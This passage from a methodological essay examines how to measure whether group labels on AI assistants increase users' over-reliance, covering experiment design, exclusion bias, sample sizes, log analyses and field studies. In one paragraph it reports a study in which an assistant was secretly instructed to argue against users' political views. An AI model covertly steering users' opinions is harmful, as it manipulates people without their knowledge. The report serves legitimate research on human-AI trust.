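Trust and distrust may also need separate scores. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) studied the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often, which has seven positive and five negative statements. They showed 1,485 people videos of a reliable and an unreliable AI system. The unreliable chatbot, for example, said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, but it still missed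 one of the usual standards for a good fit.

Measuring trust and distrust separately matters for group labels because an ingroup label might raise trust while an outgroup label raises distrust, and a single score would not distinguish these effects. However, trust and distrust were strongly correlated (r = −0.70), and some of the separation between them may come from the positive and negative wording of the statements.

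Jones and colleagues found a hint of the same separation in their fourth experiment. After seeing a mix of right and wrong advice, participants rated the AI adviser as slightly more reliable than the human one (4.0 against 3.8), but also as more deceptive (4.8 against 4.4).

If a questionnaire fails the invariance test, researchers can still compare users' estimates of the assistant's accuracy, which they need for premise 2 anyway.

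### The labelled user and the neutral control

Daniel now represents the average user of the neutral assistant in such an experiment, and Claire represents the average user who sees the maple leaf. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the two groups' first answers are equally good. Daniel and Claire both start with 55 right answers out of 100, and both have assistants that are right on 80 questions and wrong on 20.

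| Measure | Daniel (neutral) | Claire (maple leaf) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| All advice followed | 74% | 86% |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.42 | −0.90 |

When Claire starts out wrong and the assistant is right, she switches to its answer in 32 of 40 cases, while Daniel switches in 24. When she starts out right and the assistant is wrong, she keeps her answer in 6 of 15 cases, while Daniel keeps his in 10. The label has caused four more mistakes of the kind described in premise 4.

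The advice is right 80 percent of the time. Claire follows it 86 percent of the time, which is too often, and Daniel follows it 74 percent of the time, which is not often enough. A study that reported only the average distance between reliance and accuracy would find no difference between them, because both are off by six points. If it pooled the two groups, people would look perfectly calibrated, because on average they follow the advice 80 percent of the time.

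The main change is in Claire's criterion. If the label had moved her criterion to −0.90 and left her sensitivity at Daniel's level, she would have followed about 73 pieces of correct advice and 14 of incorrect advice, which is almost exactly what she did. The maple leaf has made her more willing to follow the assistant and has barely affected how well she tells correct advice from incorrect.

Daniel already followed 80 percent of the right advice, which left less room for an increase. The percentages could therefore mislead, because the label added only 10 points to the share of right advice she followed but 20 points to the share of wrong advice. Researchers should decide before seeing the data whether to test for a difference in percentages or in sensitivity, since the same answers can show a clear effect on one and almost none on the other.

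### When the label does net harm

Claire accepts more wrong answers than Daniel and still ends up more accurate. She follows eight more pieces of right advice and four more of wrong advice, so the label does net harm only if:

4 × cost of following wrong advice > 8 × cost of rejecting right advice

The label therefore harms the user overall only if following wrong advice is more than twice as bad as rejecting right advice. In a quiz, the two errors are equally bad, so the label helps her. But if she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, wrongly believing that they are could put her in hospital, while doubting a correct "yes" may only mean phoning a pharmacist.

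The threshold also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, and the label changed the percentages by the same amounts, Claire would follow 5 more pieces of right advice and 10 more of wrong advice. The label would then do net harm even if both mistakes were equally bad. If they were equally bad, the label's benefit and harm would balance when the assistant was right two thirds of the time.

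An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong could find that a label lowers users' accuracy, even though the same label would raise it with a better assistant. Researchers need many wrong answers to estimate over-reliance precisely. They can report separately how often users follow right and wrong advice, then use those rates to calculate the label's effect at more realistic levels of assistant accuracy. But this calculation assumes that users would treat a better assistant's advice the same way, and they may not if they notice how often an assistant is wrong.

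### Dropping people who fail a check

Researchers often ask participants at the end of a study whether they noticed the label or saw the assistant as intended, and exclude those who did not. Excluding them can make a group effect appear when there is none.

Suppose 100 people see the maple leaf and 100 see the neutral emblem. In each group, 40 trusting people accept 60 percent of the wrong answers and 60 sceptical people accept 20 percent, so both groups accept 36 percent overall and the maple leaf has no effect. Now suppose the researchers keep only those in the maple leaf group who say they saw the assistant as a fellow Canadian. If all of the trusting people say so but only half of the sceptical people do, the remaining 70 accept 43 percent of the wrong answers. The neutral group still accepts 36 percent, so the maple leaf appears to raise acceptance by seven points.

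Basoah and colleagues excluded nearly a fifth of their participants in this way. Because everyone used both agents, the exclusions could not leave one agent with more trusting users than the other. That imbalance is more likely when each person sees only one label, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with American and Chinese chatbots.

It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the check separately. Excluding inattentive people is less risky if researchers test attention before the label appears.

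### Claiming that trust explains the effect

Suppose Claire's group trusts the assistant more than Daniel's, and people who trust it more accept more wrong answers. These results don't establish that the label increased over-reliance by increasing trust, because the researchers assigned only the label. People who are too busy to check answers may both report high trust in the assistant and accept its mistakes, even if trust has no effect on over-reliance.

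Georganta and Ulfert's finding about trustworthiness has the same limitation, because they varied whether a teammate was an AI, not how trustworthy it seemed. To test premise 3, researchers would have to change trust directly, for instance by telling some users that the assistant got 60 of its last 100 answers right and others that it got 90 right. If this raises trust without changing how often people follow the advice, trust probably does not explain the effect of the label.

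### Guessing the purpose of the study

Someone who works with a Canadian assistant and then an American one may guess what the researchers want to find and play along. One research team told participants in its first study that they would use two different chatbots, and told them again when the bots switched. Showing each person only one label makes the purpose harder to guess.

Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about will catch some of those who guessed its purpose. A more direct check is to tell one random group that the researchers expect people to follow their own country's assistant more, and another that the researchers expect the opposite. If the two groups behave almost identically, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain much.

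Jones and colleagues also asked participants whether they had looked anything up, since anyone who had was not relying on the adviser alone, and promised full credit either way. Afterwards, they revealed the correct answers and warned that the adviser might have been instructed to mislead them. Any experiment with planted errors needs a similar debriefing so that nobody leaves believing the errors.

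### How many people the study needs

The effect of a label may be as small as the 0.12 standard deviations in the dialect experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 0.05 threshold, a study needs:

people who each see both labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.12² ≈ 545

Showing each person only one label hides the purpose of the study, but it requires about 1,090 people per group, or 3,270 for the Canadian, American and neutral assistants together. By the same calculation, Basoah and colleagues, who analysed 399 African American English speakers, had about a two in three chance of finding the effect they found.

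A study large enough to detect the gap between ingroup and outgroup may still be too small to detect the ingroup bonus. If a gap of 0.24 standard deviations consists of an ingroup bonus of 0.12 and an outgroup penalty of 0.12, detecting the gap takes about 273 people per group, but detecting the bonus alone takes 1,090 per group.

Testing whether the label works better on people who identify strongly requires an even larger sample. If half of the users are strong identifiers, detecting a difference of 0.12 between the label's effects on the two halves requires four times as many people, or about 4,360 per group.

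### Possible results

The table assumes the study is large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter. In a smaller study, "no change" could mean that the researchers missed an effect.

| Result, compared with the neutral assistant | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Users do not see the labelled assistant as a fellow member, and their reliance does not change | Premise 1 fails for this label, and the study says little about the other premises |
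| Users see it as a fellow member, but trust and reliance do not change | Membership does not affect trust in a chatbot on these questions, so premise 2 fails |
| Trust rises, but users follow no more advice | Premise 3 fails |
| Users follow more right advice but no more wrong advice | The label reduces under-reliance, perhaps because users read more closely, and premise 4 fails |
| Users follow more right and more wrong advice, with no change in sensitivity | The label makes users readier to follow any advice. If they also see the assistant as a member and overestimate its accuracy, this supports the whole claim |
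| Users follow more wrong advice but no more right advice | The label makes users worse at judging advice, and it does harm whatever the costs |
| Users follow the ingroup assistant as often as the neutral one, and the outgroup assistant less | There is an outgroup penalty but no ingroup bonus, which does not support the claim |
| Canadians and Americans both follow the Canadian assistant more | The label has a good reputation, and shared membership is not needed to explain the effect |
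| Reliance rises although users do not see the assistant as a fellow member | Something other than group identity explains the effect, such as an expectation of local knowledge |
| The effect grows after a reminder of the group and among people who define themselves by it | This is the pattern that self-categorization theory predicts, and most rival explanations do not |

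## Measuring reliance on assistants in everyday use

Even a large experiment of this kind would cover perhaps an hour of use, with an assistant the researchers picked. Outside the laboratory, Claire picks her own assistant, can tell it to write like a Canadian, and may use it for months. She seldom learns which of its answers were wrong. If it misstates a shop's refund policy and she never asks for a refund, she may go on believing the wrong answer.

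### Separating choice from effect

Comparing everyday users of a Canadian assistant with users of an unlabelled one may not isolate the label's effect, because the two assistants may attract different people. Suppose some users rarely check answers and accept 50 percent of the wrong ones, while others check often and accept 10 percent. If the label has no effect on either type but the first type prefers the Canadian assistant, that assistant's users will still accept a larger share of wrong answers on average.

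| Assistant | Rarely check | Check often | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 80 users | 20 users | 42% |
| Unlabelled | 30 users | 70 users | 22% |

The Canadian assistant seems to raise over-reliance by 20 points, although nobody would behave differently with the other one.

Researchers can avoid this by asking people what they prefer and then assigning them at random. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The AI got better ratings than the human partners only among participants who had preferred an AI. Yet its messages were about equally empathetic whether or not participants had preferred it, according to a language model that scored them.

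To study group labels, researchers would compare people who wanted the Canadian assistant and got it with people who wanted it but got the unlabelled one. Some of the second group might follow their assistant less because they were annoyed at missing out, which would make the label's effect look larger than it is.

Another option is to offer the assistant to a random group and let people decide whether to use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which patients randomly received access to a chatbot, and 17 percent of them used it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not keeps the comparison fair. If the offer affects only those who take it up, researchers can then estimate the effect on them:

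effect on those who take up the offer = difference between the whole groups ÷ share who take it up

If only 17 percent of Canadians accepted the offer of a Canadian assistant, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on those who accepted would average about 0.02 across everyone offered one. Detecting the smaller effect would take about 35 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.17²), or roughly 38,000 per group instead of 1,090. Few researchers outside the companies that run chatbots could recruit that many.

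### What conversation logs show

Conversation logs record how people use assistants when no experimenter is present. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate, mostly with ChatGPT and similar assistants. They formed 489,283 pairs, each containing an assistant's answer and the user's next message, and used a language model to classify the users' messages.

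In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be right or wrong. Users questioned 28.7 percent of these answers, either by checking them ("What is your source?") or by challenging them, which includes offering a correction. In the other 71.3 percent, they continued without visible doubt, which Biswas and Lin call accepting.

Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were wrong, so this figure is not an over-reliance rate. If 80 of every 100 answers were right, users who accepted 71 might have accepted none of the wrong ones or all 20. Users can also mistakenly challenge a correct answer.

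Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 71 percent of answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in that tenth (14.0 percent) than those that began with a writing task (5.2 percent). If people used an assistant labelled Canadian mostly for letters and an unlabelled one mostly for code, the Canadian one would seem to attract more trust even if its label had no effect.

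Logs also miss much of what matters for premises 2 to 4. If Claire privately doubts an answer but moves on, she appears in the log to have accepted it. The log doesn't show whether she worked out the discount on paper, unless she mentions it, or whether she went on to buy the item. Biswas and Lin could use only answers that received a reply, so their data leave out users who closed the window after a mistake, whether they believed it or left in disgust.

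The classification adds some uncertainty. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the model had labelled as checks or challenges and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the pages their participants visited, which captured some of the checking that does not appear in chat logs. But a page visit does not show that checking made the person more accurate. In their experiment, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search did not.

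### Developers' own measures

AI companies have far more logs than outside researchers, but their published measures have similar gaps. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's Claude models. When Claude produced a document, code or similar output, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Polished work may discourage doubt, but Anthropic notes that users may have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague.

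In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users were losing control of their own beliefs or decisions. Users appeared to have adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048 percent of the conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who act on a bad answer may never return to mention it or realize it was bad.

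They also rated how far users depended on Claude, felt attached to it or treated it as an authority. None of these scales would identify someone who trusts an assistant as a fellow group member. A user who treats the AI as a "tool or peer" and feels free to disagree gets the lowest rating on the authority scale. Yet on Turner's account, a peer is the kind of source that might change her mind.

OpenAI's test for "emotional reliance" scores the model's replies, not whether users follow wrong advice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the test uses deliberately difficult cases and that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15 percent of users have conversations that suggest heightened emotional attachment, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. Such attachment does not necessarily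 mean that users accept a chatbot's answers without checking them.

### Randomised changes to a working assistant

The strongest field method is to change the assistant for a random group of its regular users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant that 3,160 people used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

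Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another randomly chosen group had at the end, moved opinions by 0.36. One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40 percent of the people with the secretly persuasive version never encountered an argument about it.

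A maple leaf would appear in every conversation, but the wrong answers it might lead people to accept could be rare. If Claire asks ten questions a week for eight weeks and 5 percent of the answers are wrong, she gets four wrong answers. A label that raised her acceptance of them from 50 to 70 percent would add less than one mistake on average. A field experiment would therefore need many more people to detect the effect than a quiz in which half the answers are wrong.

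Velez and colleagues' results also show that relying on one trust question can be misleading. People given the persuasive version trusted the assistant about as much as the others did, but they were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

If users can customise their assistant, some will remove the label or add their own. Researchers should still analyse people by the version they were originally assigned, because dropping those who changed it would reintroduce self-selection.

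### Follow-up surveys and tasks with known answers

Researchers can use surveys to study decisions that logs don't record. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed its advice. In a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5 percent said the same, which suggests that people readily report following small suggestions.

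With users' consent, researchers could link survey answers to the conversations they concern, to check what the assistant advised and whether it was right. Records can be more reliable than memory, which is why the patient chatbot experiment combined surveys with medical records. But people who agree to this may be unusually trusting, or may be more careful because they know someone will read their messages.

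Researchers can count accepted mistakes cleanly only when a task has known answers. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, then gave them a test in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus might depend on submitting plausible uses. People whose chatbot had used their personal information did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the other participants did.

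This suggests that an assistant's seeming to know a user does not by itself make her less critical. But the study tested users only once, after the last conversation, so it cannot show whether five days of use changed anyone's over-reliance. The test was also about odd uses for a household item, which are very different from the questions people usually bring to an assistant.

### Following users over time

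*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that researchers usually measure reliance immediately after people use a system. It also describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they knew it was imperfect.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity tends to raise trust. Akbulut and colleagues' participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and said they were more willing to take its advice, whether or not it used their personal information. In the four weeks before Velez and colleagues changed their assistant, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the share of conversational behaviour showing agreement with the AI rose from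 23.0 to 28.5 percent.

These increases are not necessarily over-reliance, since users may have learned that the assistant was usually right. Some users also differ from the average. For *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) surveyed 27 young adults three times over four weeks as they used Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. Some grew more comfortable with it, others became more critical, and none described a strong social bond.

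People can also become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, which a single satisfaction score would not show. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to seek a relationship lost some of their appeal with repeated use, yet people became more distressed at the thought of separation.

Dropout can also bias the results of panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. Suppose 100 users rate their trust at an average of 5 out of 7, and the 20 who trust the assistant least, with an average of 2, stop using it. The average among those who remain is 5.75, although nobody has changed their mind. Companies replace their models too, so people may rely on an assistant more in June than in January because it has become more accurate.

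None of these studies varied a shared-group label, so it is still unknown whether the effect of a maple leaf grows as Claire gets used to it or fades as she learns the assistant's track record.

### Planted errors and inferred identities

In everyday use, a planted error could lead a participant to take the wrong medicine or miss a deadline before researchers can correct it, whereas in a laboratory they can correct it within the hour. Researchers should therefore plant errors only in sessions that participants have agreed to, use harmless questions, and give the correct answers straight afterwards. Warning people about errors will probably make them more careful, so over-reliance may look rarer than it is.

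Researchers could avoid planting errors by randomising the label and then looking for mistakes the model makes on its own, which should be equally common under each label. But anyone who finds a dangerous answer ought to tell the user, even if that spoils the measurement. Luettgau and colleagues used an automatic filter to stop harmful advice before anyone saw it. They estimated that without the filter, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

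Researchers might be tempted to infer which users share a group with the assistant, since dialect and questions in chat logs can suggest a person's nationality, politics or sexuality. But users who asked for help with a letter did not agree to that, and a list of inferred identities could be harmful if it leaked. A company could also use the list to decide which group label to show each user.

The inferences would also be wrong for some people. A label might raise acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points among real members and have no effect on others. If a quarter of the supposed members are not members, researchers will then measure an effect of only 7.5 points. Asking people directly, and letting them decline, is more respectful and more accurate. Sharma and colleagues protected privacy by working with summaries of many conversations, but privacy restrictions also meant they had to study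 each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time.

### Possible responses

Researchers have tested telling people promptly about an adviser's errors, though only with unlabelled advisers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, this feedback helped people resist a bad adviser but not a good adviser's rare mistakes. It is also hard to provide in everyday use, because a developer who knew an answer was wrong would have corrected it before sending it. A company could recheck old answers with a newer model and notify users of mistakes, but this is only a proposal.

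Showing sources may help users find errors themselves. Biswas and Lin found links in only 1.33 percent of the answers they analysed. Users were more likely to check or challenge these answers than answers without links, but the links were not added at random, so the questions people asked may explain the difference.

Developers could also stop assistants from claiming to share a user's group. If Claire wants, an assistant could write "colour" and quote Canadian prices without saying "we Canadians". Nobody has shown that this would reduce over-reliance. The experiments with national labels and dialects give little reason to expect a large benefit, but users would lose little if assistants dropped claims of membership that don't indicate accuracy.

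Seaborn suggests that "artificial agent" may be a category of its own, which could leave less room for a shared nationality. This is an argument for making it plain that an assistant is artificial, but reminders alone may not make people cautious. Luettgau and colleagues clearly told participants that the advice they received came from a language model and should be treated with care, and about three quarters still reported following it. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may still have had some effect.

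Nobody seems to have tested such a reminder on an assistant with a shared-group label. Researchers could show the reminder to a random half of the users in each condition. If it works by weakening the sense of shared membership, it should reduce reliance on the Canadian assistant more than on the unlabelled one. If it reduces reliance on both equally, it is only making people warier of chatbots, and they may also reject more correct answers.
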